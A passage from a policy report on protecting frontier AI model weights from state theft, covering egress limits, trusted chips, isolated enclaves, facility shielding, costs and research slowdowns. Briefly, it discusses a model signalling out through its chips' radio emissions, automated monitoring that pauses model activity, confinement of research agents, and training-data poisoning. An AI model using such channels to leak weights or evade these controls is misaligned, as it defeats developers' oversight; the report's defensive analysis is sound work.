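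| More traffic and a compressed copy | 200 gigabytes | 40 megabytes | 5.8 days |
| All three changes | 1 terabyte | 40 megabytes | 29 days |

Larger models help the defender because a word of text takes up the same space however many weights produced it. The benefit may be greater than the table shows. If a model uses all its weights for every token, making it five times larger requires about five times as much computing per token, so the same chips produce a fifth of the text. A developer that lowered the limit to match would turn 580 days into about 40 years. The effect is weaker for the many large models that use only some of their weights for each token.

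More traffic helps the thief, because the developer has to raise the limit as the service grows. Spreading customers over ten sites doesn't solve this by itself, because each site holds the same weights and a thief inside all ten could take a different tenth from each.

Compression also helps the thief, so a developer should set its limit according to the smallest copy worth stealing. The table uses RAND's assumption that this copy is a tenth of the original file's size.

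The developer can also reduce how much data it sends out. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the protected area, or sending out only summarized results. If reasoning makes up three quarters of the tokens, removing it lets the developer cut the limit on outgoing data to a quarter, so the theft takes four times as long.

The 1 percent figure is the least reliable, because nobody can easily measure how much data a skilled thief could hide in ordinary answers. Anthropic's tool for checking whether answers come from a particular set of weights might help, since answers that hide stolen data should differ from the model's usual ones. A state may also have plenty of time. IAPS notes that Chinese state hackers have stayed undetected in critical American networks for months or years.

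A very strict limit would remove the need to guess. For SL4, RAND suggests a yearly limit of 5 percent of the weights' size. For a two-terabyte model, that is about three kilobytes a second, or some 800 tokens. The service in the example sends more than 1,200 times as much, so for a large commercial service, an egress limit mostly gives more time to detect a theft.

The limit also has to cover every way data can leave. IAPS lists three: the main network, the separate network that technicians use to manage the machines, and covert channels such as radio emissions. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) discusses a similar problem for devices that would inspect AI traffic to verify international agreements. These devices work only if they intercept all or almost all communication.

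No egress limit can protect small secrets such as research ideas or encryption keys. A thief could send out a 32-byte key in less than a thousandth of a second, even at 1 percent of the traffic in the example. A thief who already had an encrypted backup of the weights would need only the key to decrypt it.

### Encrypted weights and trusted chips

Confidential computing aims to make the weights unreadable to everything except the chip that runs the model. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and nobody can read that key out. When the chip starts up, it accepts only firmware (its built-in software) that the manufacturer has signed, and it records what it has loaded. In a step called attestation, the chip signs this record with its secret key and sends it to a server that holds the decryption key for the weights. If the chip is genuine and runs approved software, the server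 releases the decryption key. The chip then decrypts the weights in memory that the rest of the machine can't read, and encrypts its results before they leave.

With confidential computing, a hacker or cloud technician who controlled the machine would see only encrypted data. This would partly answer Habryka's objection that Anthropic's weights can't be more secure than the cloud companies that hold them.

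The weights still exist in readable form inside the chip, so the chip is the place to attack. Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, would avoid this, but Anthropic and the security company Irregular explain in a joint paper that it isn't yet practical at the scale and speed AI needs.

Thiergart and colleagues find that current chips don't meet SL5 requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the ordinary processor next to them, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees, though a state might well get someone into the building.

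Chips also lack protection against composition attacks, in which an intruder runs approved operations in an order that leaks data. Checking each operation separately doesn't help, because each is harmless on its own. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the chip checks the whole sequence and doesn't trust the ordinary processor at all. A developer could instead merge many small operations into a few large ones and check that no combination of those leaks anything. This wouldn't require the chipmaker's help, but the software would be harder to write.

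A frontier model needs many chips that constantly pass data to each other, and someone could tap the links between them. In a rack of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, these links carry a total of 260 terabytes a second, according to VentureBeat, which is enough to move a two-terabyte model in about eight thousandths of a second. Encryption for these links has to be built into the hardware to keep up with that speed.

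Developers that use several makes of chip have a further problem, because each make has its own security design and the weights are only as secure as the weakest chip or data center that runs them (Jang, *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*). Anthropic would have to wait for all its chip suppliers to close these gaps, or keep its most valuable models off some of its chips.

The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth among AI security priorities. They ranked a tamper-proof module for weights, like the device RAND proposed for SL5, eighth. Confidential computing is worth having despite its gaps because it stops many attacks that begin with a hacked server. But a developer aiming for SL5 can't yet count on it as one of its independent layers of defense against a state.

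### Separate systems, one-way links and proofs

Data moves constantly around an ordinary AI data center, which Guo and Tomlinson divide into four zones: computing, storage, user access and management. Storage systems fetch data from outside and may share models with other organizations, and administrators can reconfigure computing and storage from the management zone. An intruder in one zone can therefore look for a path into the others.

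In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, the developer keeps all its sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. Smaller areas within that network, called weight enclaves, hold the weights and everything that has to read them, including the systems that train the model, run it and study its internals. Code can enter an enclave only after it has been tested and signed, and nobody can write code interactively inside one. Most research happens outside the enclaves, on the rest of the isolated network.

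The design allows for AI systems that do research. A model inside the enclave could plan an experiment and send the plan out across the capped boundary. A less capable model outside would turn the plan into code and run it on a confined machine with few privileges. The results would go back into the enclave. This keeps unreviewed code away from the weights and uses very little of the egress limit.

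The risk is greatest where data crosses from one area to another. A data diode is a device that sends data in only one direction, for example by having a light source at one end of an optical fiber and only a light sensor at the other. A software flaw can't reverse the flow, so if requests come in through a diode, an intruder can't use the same link to send weights out.

With a diode, the receiver can't confirm that data arrived, so the sender has to repeat it or add error-correction data. Diodes also don't stop harmful data from traveling in the permitted direction. A facility that answers questions needs an outgoing link as well, so it still has to limit how much data can leave through that link.

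Something also has to check what passes through these links, and a flaw in that checker would let an attacker in. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a component does what its specification requires for every possible input. Testing can't cover every input, because even a 16-byte message has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying a billion a second would take about 10²² years.

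A proof can rule out whole classes of zero-days in the component it covers, but it doesn't help if the engineers specified the wrong behavior or someone tampered with the hardware underneath. Proofs are also slow to produce. The one for seL4, an operating-system core with about 8,700 lines of C code, took around 20 person-years, including building the tools. That much work is practical for a small checker at a boundary, but not for the software that trains a model.

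### Checking equipment and data

Someone who can alter a chip during manufacturing can bypass all of its protections. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want developers to rank their suppliers by importance, assess them continuously, and pass security requirements on to subcontractors. Important parts go through X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. Before accepting a delivery of AI chips, the developer tests a sample. It tries to read the protected memory from outside, checks that attestation works, and tries to load unsigned software, which the chip should reject.

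Testing a sample of chips can reveal widespread tampering but is likely to miss a few altered ones. Suppose a delivery of 100,000 chips contains 100 altered ones, and the tests always recognize them. A sample of 500 has about a 39 percent chance of including at least one. If only ten chips are altered, the chance falls to about 5 percent. A flaw planted in the original design would be in every chip, but the testers would have no clean chip to compare it with.

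Buying the same kind of equipment from different suppliers helps protect against a backdoor in any one product. Where the isolated network connects two sites, the draft standard requires at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies, so a backdoor in one doesn't expose the traffic. This wouldn't protect against a weakness in a cipher that both devices use, which has been a more serious worry since the encryption warning of December 2026.

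In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that the industry doesn't have time to move its supply chain to the United States and needs other controls to compensate. A US government program that vets chip factories could help with some parts, but private companies can use it only for work on government contracts.

Training data also comes from outside and, like a chip, can carry an attack. Under the draft standard, all outside data first goes into a separate staging area. Software scans it for poisoned examples and for text that could make a model misbehave, and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. If a scanner caught 99 percent of poisoned documents, an attacker who wanted to get 250 through would have to submit about 25,000. Generating that many with a language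 model is cheap, but thousands of flagged documents would give the reviewers a strong warning.

### The building and the people in it

The draft standard's building requirements borrow from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms where people handle secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form an enclosure without gaps. There are no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind someone else. Phones and other wireless devices stay outside.

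Shielding blocks the radio signals that working equipment gives off. The racks that hold the weights also get their own shielding, which must cut signals across a wide range of frequencies by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. This protects against spies with sensitive receivers. It would also block messages from a model that had learned to send them by varying the radio emissions of its own chips, which Thiergart and colleagues consider possible. IAPS believes today's AI hardware is poorly defended against attacks that use such emissions, and adds that secret chip designs make this hard for independent researchers to check.

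ICD 705 was not written for AI data centers. A large AI facility uses as much power as a city, and every power cable and cooling pipe has to pass through the enclosure without letting information leak out. Thiergart and colleagues think the rules may need an update, and they haven't settled how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression between protected areas.

Staff fall into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary employees to the custodians of the weights. Everyone fills out a disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances. At the two highest levels, investigators also interview the employee and people who know them. The developer repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only custodians may enter the protected area without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times.

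Operations on the weights also need approval from two people, including at least one custodian. Suppose a state has recruited two of 50 custodians, and the system picks two at random to approve each operation. It would pick both spies about once in 1,225 operations. If the spies can choose when they work together, the rule gives almost no protection, so the developer has to control the rotation.

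A company can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5, how to screen foreign employees to the same standard, and how much monitoring privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois allow. Government clearances exclude foreign employees and, according to Thiergart, take too long for the AI industry.

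### The SL5 Task Force's standard

The SL5 Task Force is a nonprofit group of about 100 technical specialists and a smaller number of security executives, founded in March 2025. Its contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The first draft of its standard, dated March 2026, states that contributors' names don't imply endorsement. The draft has 43 controls in ten families, which add to the general catalog of security controls that NIST maintains for the US government, so a developer that already uses the catalog can see what SL5 would change.

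The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. A developer that adopted all 43 would still need most of the controls the US government requires for classified systems, and others the Task Force has not yet written.

Chips take the longest. Their security features have to be in the design before the manufacturer sends it to the factory, so developers have to negotiate them years before they buy. If a chip takes two years from design to delivery and another six months to test and install, its manufacturer would have to accept the requirements by mid-2026 for the chip to be running at the start of 2029.

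A building's security also has to be planned early, because shielding is part of the walls, and the cables and pipes that pass through them must be compatible with it. IAPS notes that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option. A developer also needs years to set up a vetting program, train custodians and build relationships with the agencies that might help it.

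The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a range of three to six months. The plan is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty, because a developer can prepare the slow parts now and put off the most inconvenient ones. But six months is long enough for a state to steal a model that has already crossed a dangerous threshold, so the developer would have to decide at least six months before training such a model, based on a forecast.

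The target date may also be too late. The standard is mainly for developers that are close to fully automating AI research, which Anthropic considers plausible as early as 2027. The Institute for Security and Technology itself thinks that, without a change of course, automated research will probably arrive before SL5.

The most important open question is how to connect distant sites. Under the draft standard, each weight enclave has to fit in one building, and no network may link two enclaves directly. Anything too large for the egress limit has to travel on encrypted disks. Yet developers may want to train one model at several sites, because few places have enough power for all the chips.

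When groups of chips at several sites train a model together, each group computes changes to the weights, and the groups combine their changes after every step. For a model with a trillion weights, the uncompressed changes take up about two terabytes. If a step takes ten seconds, the sites have to exchange that amount 8,640 times a day. A link fast enough for this could also transmit the whole model in ten seconds, so an egress limit that allowed the training could not prevent theft of the model.

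Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could train separately and exchange their changes to the model by courier once a day. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind trained small language models with 500 steps between exchanges and got results as good as with constant communication. At ten seconds a step, 500 steps take about 83 minutes, so a daily courier would require gaps about 17 times longer, on a far larger model, and nobody has shown that this works. The other option is a fast encrypted link, but the Task Force isn't sure that any long-distance connection can be secure enough against a state.

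### RAND's secure inference data center

Running a finished model, called inference, is much more predictable than training one. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility that only runs inference. The facility combines strict separation between systems, data diodes, and formally verified rules for how those systems communicate. Engineers design the site from its purpose down to its circuits and include only the features it needs.

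A request might enter such a facility through one diode, and a small verified component would check that it was plain text in the expected format. Another component would check the model's answer before it left through a second diode. An attacker who controlled the model's software would still have to get the weights out over a slow link, past a component that no one knows how to subvert.

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) show how such a design can be developed. Comer works at RAND, and the choices they presented in March closely resemble the constraints in the design RAND published in August. They began with the losses the site has to prevent, then removed every step and feature it could do without. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has limited potential. The table lists their five main choices and the likely security benefit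 of each.

| Topic | Choice | What becomes harder for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The site can answer late and go offline at times | Causing an outage so that staff skip security steps to end it |
| Software and connections | Fixed software and no networking | Getting in through an update or an online connection |
| Design | Custom-built for one purpose | Exploiting flaws in features the site doesn't need |
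| Deliveries | Few physical items come in | Smuggling in altered equipment |
| People | As few as possible on site | Recruiting or impersonating someone inside |

RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that limited connections, fixed software and restricted access make them unsuitable for most other uses. It believes developers could build them today with proven technology. In 2024 it concluded that nobody could yet reach SL5, but it was considering systems that stay connected to the internet. The new design is possible largely because it does without that connection.

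The claim is plausible, because diodes and formally verified software already protect other sensitive systems. But RAND also recommends starting work on detailed designs and prototypes now, so the complete facility has not yet faced a serious test attack. Fixed software also creates a security risk, because staff can't quickly repair flaws discovered later.

### Why a training site is harder to protect

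An inference site never has to let the weights out. They can arrive on encrypted disks and stay until staff destroy them. A training site has to send the finished weights out before anyone else can use the model, so it needs at least one approved way to export a complete copy. An attacker who corrupts that procedure can bypass the egress limit.

A training site also takes in far more data than an inference site, and much of it comes from strangers. Staff at an inference site can restrict requests to short text in a fixed format, but training data includes trillions of tokens of text and code, along with pictures and video. If reviewers read one document in a million, they would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of seeing any of 250 poisoned ones. A poisoned document can also change the model permanently, whereas a harmful request to a finished model doesn't change its weights.

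Inference software can stay the same for months, but researchers who train models change their code many times a day, and any change to a verified component undoes the verification. They also need to look inside the model to find out why a run went wrong, and a thief wants the same kind of access. An inference site, by contrast, can operate with a few technicians who never read the weights.

A training site has the advantage that it doesn't need to serve outside customers and can do without an internet connection. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* covers only training sites with a single owner and a single user, because inference and other types of hardware and ownership make the problem much more complicated. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether inference could continue at all at SL5. RAND's design suggests that it can for users who accept delays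 and fixed software, but that is very different from serving a chatbot to millions of customers.

A developer could therefore build secure inference sites first, while it works out how to protect training. This would suit a government that wants to use a model in a crisis and needs to know that nobody has altered it. It would do much less to prevent theft, because copies of the weights would remain at the training site and wherever else the developer serves the model.

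## What stronger security costs in money

There appears to be no public estimate of what it would cost a whole company to reach SL3, SL4 or SL5. The available figures cover single items or single buildings, and some are little more than guesses. But they are enough to show which items are expensive and to estimate a rough cost range for one large data center.

### What a developer has to pay for

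| Item | Where it starts | What it becomes at higher levels | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff | SL1, with one person | About 100 people at SL4 | Size of the company |
| Monitoring | SL1, with logs of who opens the weights | Traffic analysis at SL3, weekly equipment searches at SL5 | Staff and sites |
| Outside testers | SL2 | An elite team that attacks each layer separately, from SL3 | Layers of defense |
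| Vetting | SL3 | A program like the one for nuclear weapons staff, at SL4 | Staff |
| Duplicated systems | SL3, with two layers of defense | Eight layers and a separate isolated network at SL5 | Amount of isolated work |
| Special hardware | SL4, apart from security keys | Tamperproof devices for the weights at SL5 | Chips and sites |
| Lost chip efficiency | SL4, through encryption and code checks | More checks at SL5 | Chips |
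| Guarded buildings | SL5 | Shielded walls, interlocking doors and armed guards | Sites |

Costs that grow with the number of staff are fairly small for a large developer. RAND's SL3 benchmark implies 265 security specialists for a company of Anthropic's size, which would cost about $133 million a year if each specialist costs $500,000. Thorough background checks on all 5,300 employees, at $10,000 each, would add $53 million.

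Guards are cheaper still. The government building rules that Thiergart and colleagues adapt for SL5 require a response to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is stored in the open, and within 15 if it is locked away. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five guards, so ten posts would cost $7.5 million a year at $150,000 per guard. These salaries and prices are assumptions, but the total of about $190 million a year is roughly what Anthropic earned in one day in the third quarter of 2026.

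Realistic testing costs more than ordinary testing because a team that imitates a state attacker needs zero-days. Ten would cost $25 million at the top of the price range RAND quotes, and each stops working against the developer once the developer fixes the flaw.

Costs that grow with the number of chips are much larger. McKinsey, a consulting firm, forecasts $5.2 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure. About 15 percent would go to land, materials and site development and 25 percent to power, leaving about 60 percent for chips and other computing equipment. At that share, the equipment in a $38 billion, one-gigawatt data center would cost about $22.8 billion. If encryption and security checks used up 5 percent of the equipment's output, the developer would need another $1.2 billion of equipment to make up the loss.

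### The published estimates

The largest figure comes from *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* by Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of weight security. Nevo writes that full-scale SL5 facilities owned by the US government would require "tens of billions in funding", but gives no breakdown. An ordinary one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion, so most of that sum may be for chips and buildings that a developer would need anyway.

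The smallest estimate comes from MIRI, which puts the parts for retrofitted shielding and sensors at under 1 percent of the cost of the computing cluster, or less than $380 million for the $38 billion site. The estimate is based on three weeks of research and covers only parts, not labor, guards or inspections.

MIRI's design is for verifying treaties, and it also allows leaks of a few kilobits a second. At five kilobits a second, two terabytes of weights would take about 100 years to leak. Encryption keys and research ideas are much smaller, so protecting them would cost more.

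RAND's summary of its inference-only SL5 design gives no price. Any price for an SL5 site would be uncertain for now, because the requirements aren't final. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding, or whether the weights need their own rack, room or building.

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, proposes a government center for testing advanced models, with its own high-security computing. The center would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The setup cost is less than 1 percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt data center, mainly because testing models takes far less computing than training them or serving them to millions of customers.

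The NSA's data center in Utah, completed in 2014, is a closer comparison. It reportedly cost about $1.5 billion, by some accounts not counting the computers, and draws 65 megawatts, so it cost about $23 million per megawatt. McKinsey's percentages suggest about $15 million per megawatt for the site and power of a commercial AI data center. Secure construction therefore costs about 50% more by this loose comparison, which ignores inflation and the higher unit costs of small sites.

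### A rough range for one site

The next table applies these figures to the $38 billion data center. The lower case assumes security adds 50 percent to the cost of the site alone, and the higher case assumes it adds 50 percent to the cost of both the site and the power supply. The other percentages are illustrative.

| Item | Lower case | Higher case |
|---|---|---|
| Secure construction | $2.9 billion | $7.6 billion |
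| Equipment to replace lost chip output | $1.2 billion (5% lost) | $5.7 billion (20% lost) |
| Extra shielding and sensors | $0.4 billion (1% of the site's cost) | $1.1 billion (3%) |
| Total | $4.4 billion | $14.4 billion |
| Share of the site's cost | 12% | 38% |

For comparison, liquid cooling adds 7 to 10 percent to construction costs in the figures Epoch AI uses. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, costs $32 billion, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. On the same assumptions, securing it would cost $3.7 billion to $12 billion.

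The totals leave out staff, slower research, and the cost of developing equipment that doesn't exist yet. They are for securing the whole site. A developer that gave the strongest protection to only a tenth of its chips would pay much less, but it would have to keep its most valuable weights off the rest.

### Why refitting costs more

Workers can install a shielded enclosure in a new building before the machines arrive, but in a working data center they would have to move racks, disconnect power and cooling lines, and seal every opening again.

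Most of the extra cost comes from idle chips. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data center a year late costs more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5 percent of its total value. If the loss grows in proportion to size, a one-gigawatt site would lose about $5 billion for each year of delay, or $14 million a day. If closing a site costs as much per day as opening it late, $3 billion of building work that closed the site for five months would cost about $5.1 billion in total.

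Chips are the worst case because nobody can add a missing hardware feature later. If the chips can't keep the weights encrypted when the host machine is compromised, the developer has to replace the chips, which could cost up to $22.8 billion at this site. Waiting for the next generation avoids most of that cost, since developers replace chips every few years anyway, but it leaves the weights exposed until then.

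Refitting later can be the better choice, because the developer might never need the protection. Building it in for $3 billion is cheaper on average than refitting for $5.1 billion only if the chance of needing it is above 59 percent. Partial preparation is easier to justify. If spending $300 million on the original design would avoid the five-month closure, it would pay off as long as the chance of needing the protection was above about one in seven. Nevo recommends this kind of preparation nationally, with the government developing the tools for SL5 before anyone decides to use them.

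Monitoring also becomes expensive when false alarms leave chips idle. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about how to contain an intrusion. At $14 million a day in lost computing time, one false alarm a week that stopped the site for an hour would cost about $30 million a year. Existing security standards don't fit training clusters well, so each developer has to improvise its own controls and pay separately for much the same engineering.

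### How much is worth spending

Two professors at the University of Maryland published the standard model of this decision. Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), weigh the cost of security against the losses it prevents. Let v be the chance of a breach with no extra spending, L the loss if one happens, and z the amount spent. In one version of the model, spending lowers the chance of a breach to

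v ÷ (αz + 1)

where α measures how well the money works. The company wants to minimize the sum of its expected loss and its spending:

vL ÷ (αz + 1) + z

The best amount is where one more dollar of spending prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives (αz + 1)² = vLα, and so

z* = (√(vLα) − 1) ÷ α

If vLα is 1 or less, the best amount to spend is zero. Suppose v is 10 percent and spending $100 million would halve the risk, so α is 0.01 per million dollars.

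| Loss from a breach | Expected loss with no spending | Best spending | Chance of a breach afterward | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $100 million | $0 | 10% | $100 million |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $216 million | 3.2% | $316 million |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | $900 million | 1% | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | $3.1 billion | 0.3% | $3.2 billion |

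When the potential loss grows from $10 billion to $100 billion, optimal spending rises only about fourfold, because each further cut in risk costs more than the last. The remaining expected loss roughly triples, so a developer whose models become more valuable can spend the optimal amount every year and still expect to lose more.

The model also limits how much a company should spend. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later paper on using the model, explains that the best amount never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss for two broad classes of breach formula, and reports that mathematicians extended this result to many others. With the formula used here, the limit is 25 percent. Gordon and Loeb also found that a company shouldn't necessarily concentrate on its most vulnerable information, since that may be too expensive to protect. A developer's research ideas may be too expensive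 to protect for this reason.

### Where the model falls short

The model holds v, the initial chance of a breach, fixed, although a more valuable AI model attracts more attackers. Suppose v rises from 10 to 30 percent when the loss rises from $10 billion to $100 billion. The best spending is then about $1.6 billion, compared with $900 million if v had stayed at 10 percent, and the remaining expected loss is $1.7 billion instead of $1 billion. However, good security also raises an attacker's cost per success, which may persuade some attackers not to try.

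Nobody knows α either. If halving the risk cost $500 million instead of $100 million, a company facing a $10 billion loss should spend $207 million, almost the same as before, but its remaining chance of a breach would be 7.1 percent instead of 3.2 percent. A sensible-looking budget is therefore weak evidence of how safe a company is. Companies can't easily estimate α from experience, because they never see which attacks would have succeeded without the spending.

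The most serious problem for a frontier developer is that security against states may improve only in large steps. The formula assumes that every extra dollar helps a little, but a half-finished isolated network may not stop any state. Suppose the $4.4 billion package from the lower case above would cut the chance of a breach from 10 to 1 percent, and anything cheaper would achieve nothing. The package is then worth buying if a breach would cost more than about $49 billion. If a breach would cost $50 billion, the expected loss is $5 billion and the package costs 88 percent of that. This is far above the 37 percent limit, so a manager who treated the limit as a general rule would reject a worthwhile investment.

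### Private and public losses

L is different for a company than for the public. Nevo gives the example of a foreign government planting backdoors in American AI systems for use in a war, which would not reduce the company's profits in peacetime. IAPS points out that a breach can also harm competitors, and the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that disruptions at data centers could cause failures in other critical systems.

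Suppose a theft would cost the developer $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion. Counting only its own loss, the developer spends $216 million on security, which leaves a 3.2 percent chance of a breach. Counting all the losses, it should spend $900 million. The $684 million shortfall adds almost $2.2 billion to society's expected loss, so society is about $1.5 billion worse off after subtracting the money saved.

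The $684 million is more than a tenth of Anthropic's estimated spending on research, training and internal use in the first half of 2026. Nevo argues that a company that spends heavily on security puts itself at a competitive disadvantage if the other leading companies don't do the same.

A 1 percent fall in the value of a developer worth $1.5 trillion would cost its shareholders $15 billion, and the risk of that loss might justify much of the security spending the public would want. But investors can't react to a state's theft if it stays secret, so the gap between private and public losses is probably widest for the attackers that cost the most to stop.

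### Ways to close the gap

Governments could require better security. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared four governance approaches in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, drawing on expert interviews and seven American security programs in industries such as nuclear power and health care. They rate compulsory standards highest for security and compliance but expect them to burden industry most. Self-regulation with government help places no new burden on companies but does little for security.

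Between those two, the government could buy only from developers that meet a standard, or the industry could certify its own members. Both approaches are voluntary, so developers might stay out if the standard is strict. The ratings are the researchers' judgments, but the pattern is plausible.

Mitch and colleagues also set out the main objections to strict rules: they could limit innovation, shut out small firms and weaken American competitiveness. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would shut out fewer small firms, because few of them train such models. Rules for American companies would stop them from undercutting one another on security, but wouldn't bind their Chinese rivals. Regulators could also choose the wrong measures, since experts disagree about which ones would stop state attackers.

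With a subsidy, the government doesn't have to force developers to spend more on security, but a large subsidy is hard to justify to taxpayers. If the government paid half the security bill, the developer in the example would raise its security spending from $216 million to $347 million. Getting it to spend $900 million would take a 90 percent subsidy, or $810 million of public money, for a company that may be worth more than a trillion dollars. Companies would also have a reason to relabel ordinary costs as security.

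Public research is a more efficient subsidy because every developer can use the results. IAPS and Nevo both want the government to fund work on secure chips and other defenses. In the model, this research raises α. If halving the risk cost $50 million instead of $100 million, the developer would spend $174 million and reduce the chance of a breach to 2.2 percent. The developer would keep part of the benefit by spending less, but everyone would still be safer. Some of the most useful knowledge may be hard to share, because the US government has withheld some of its tamper protection technology as too sensitive.

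Liability would make a developer pay for the harm that others suffer from a theft. If courts could make it pay the full $90 billion, it would choose to spend $900 million on security without a regulator telling it how. In practice, a victim would have to show that a stolen model caused the harm, and a developer can't pay damages larger than its assets. Secret thefts weaken the incentive further. If only 20 percent came to light, the developer would expect to lose $28 billion per theft and would spend $429 million on security. Liability could also encourage a developer to keep quiet about thefts it discovers. Insurers could correct some of these problems by charging careless developers more. IAPS suggests that a common security standard would help developers prove to insurers how well protected they are.

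Shared facilities would spread the cost of the most expensive buildings. If five developers split $10 billion of security costs equally, each would pay $2 billion. Nevo proposes that the government own SL5 data centers and run them through partnerships with companies, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The program would begin with small pilot sites that only run finished models. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model found to be dangerous after training.

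But a shared site would hold several companies' weights in one place, making it a more attractive target for thieves and saboteurs. Developers would have to trust the government and one another, and agree on who could use the chips when there weren't enough. Government ownership doesn't guarantee security, since foreign hackers frequently get into high-security government systems, as IAPS points out.

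Research and pilot sites are the best place to start, because they cost little compared with a full data center and would show what the stronger measures cost. Requirements for SL3 needn't wait for this work, since most of that level uses equipment developers can already buy. Requiring SL5 now would be premature, because nobody sells the chips developers would need to comply.

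## What stronger security costs in speed and access

A developer worth more than a trillion dollars can afford guards and shielded walls more easily than it can make up for lost time. Strict security slows almost everyone who works on a model, and it limits who else can use or examine it.

### How restrictions slow research

Waiting for approval slows quick tests of small ideas the most. If an experiment takes ten hours and approval takes two, a researcher who runs one at a time completes about 17 percent fewer experiments. If the experiment takes five days, the same wait reduces the number completed by less than 2 percent. Researchers can offset some of the delay by running several experiments at once. Reviews also take up a second person's time. If a colleague spends half an hour checking every four hours' worth of code, review accounts for 11 percent of their combined working time.

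On an isolated network, researchers can't look something up online or download a tool when they need it. Getting results out may be harder still, especially for people who study how models work inside. If a model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, a full record of its internal activity takes up two megabytes per token. Under RAND's suggested SL3 quota of a gigabyte a month, a researcher could export the record for about 375 words of text, so the analysis would have to happen inside the protected system.

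Developers that limit outside software can write their own replacements, but these may be less secure at first because they have had fewer users to find their flaws. In *Implications of the AI security gap*, a researcher at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, guesses that a frontier developer's staff use a very long list of programs, many of them maintained by individuals in their spare time. Anthropic is replacing some outside software with its own, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

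A developer has to cut the number of people with access sharply before it is likely to keep out every spy. In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) predicted that the leading American developer would reduce the number of staff who know its latest research secrets from about 2,000 to 200 and then to about 100 during 2027. He assumed that up to 1 percent of them would be leaking to a rival. At 1 percent, the chance of at least one spy is 87 percent in a group of 200 and 63 percent in a group of 100. It falls below half only when the group has fewer than about 70 people.

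Compartments also limit what colleagues can learn from one another. Two hundred researchers form 19,900 pairs who could compare notes, but splitting them into ten separate teams of 20 leaves only 1,900. Most of the lost pairs would never have talked about work anyway, but nobody knows which conversation will produce a good idea. Thiergart said in 2025 that the extreme compartments typical of US government programs would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. She also doubted that frontier engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside a data center.

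The Apollo researcher thinks strict security may slow safety research even more than other research, because much safety work consists of testing the most capable model in many ways. Companies can partly correct for this by giving safety teams priority, but that doesn't help a researcher whose results are too large to export.

### What companies have given up so far

No developer appears to have published measurements of how fast its researchers worked before and after a security change. The best evidence comes from work that companies stopped or postponed in 2026, and the companies themselves supplied most of that evidence.

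In early April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research, when necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and took some researchers off training. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

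The 150 engineers were between 3 and 8 percent of Anthropic's staff, judging by its size before and after that spring. Two to three months of their time is 25 to 38 years of work, which would cost $12 million to $19 million at $500,000 per person per year. Postponing features probably cost far more, but outsiders can't estimate how much.

In August, OpenAI paused internal work on its then-unreleased model Astra wherever that work didn't meet its stricter new controls, Reuters reported. It also introduced monitoring that automatically pauses a model's activity if staff can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes, according to Fortune (2026). The monitoring reportedly adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the model use it covers. OpenAI hasn't said what share of use it covers, but if the share is a quarter, the overall computing cost rises by about 5 percent.

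The clearest trade of speed for security came in November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment (how well its behavior matches what its developers intend). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had moved dozens of people from its training and inference teams to security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. Business Today reports that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

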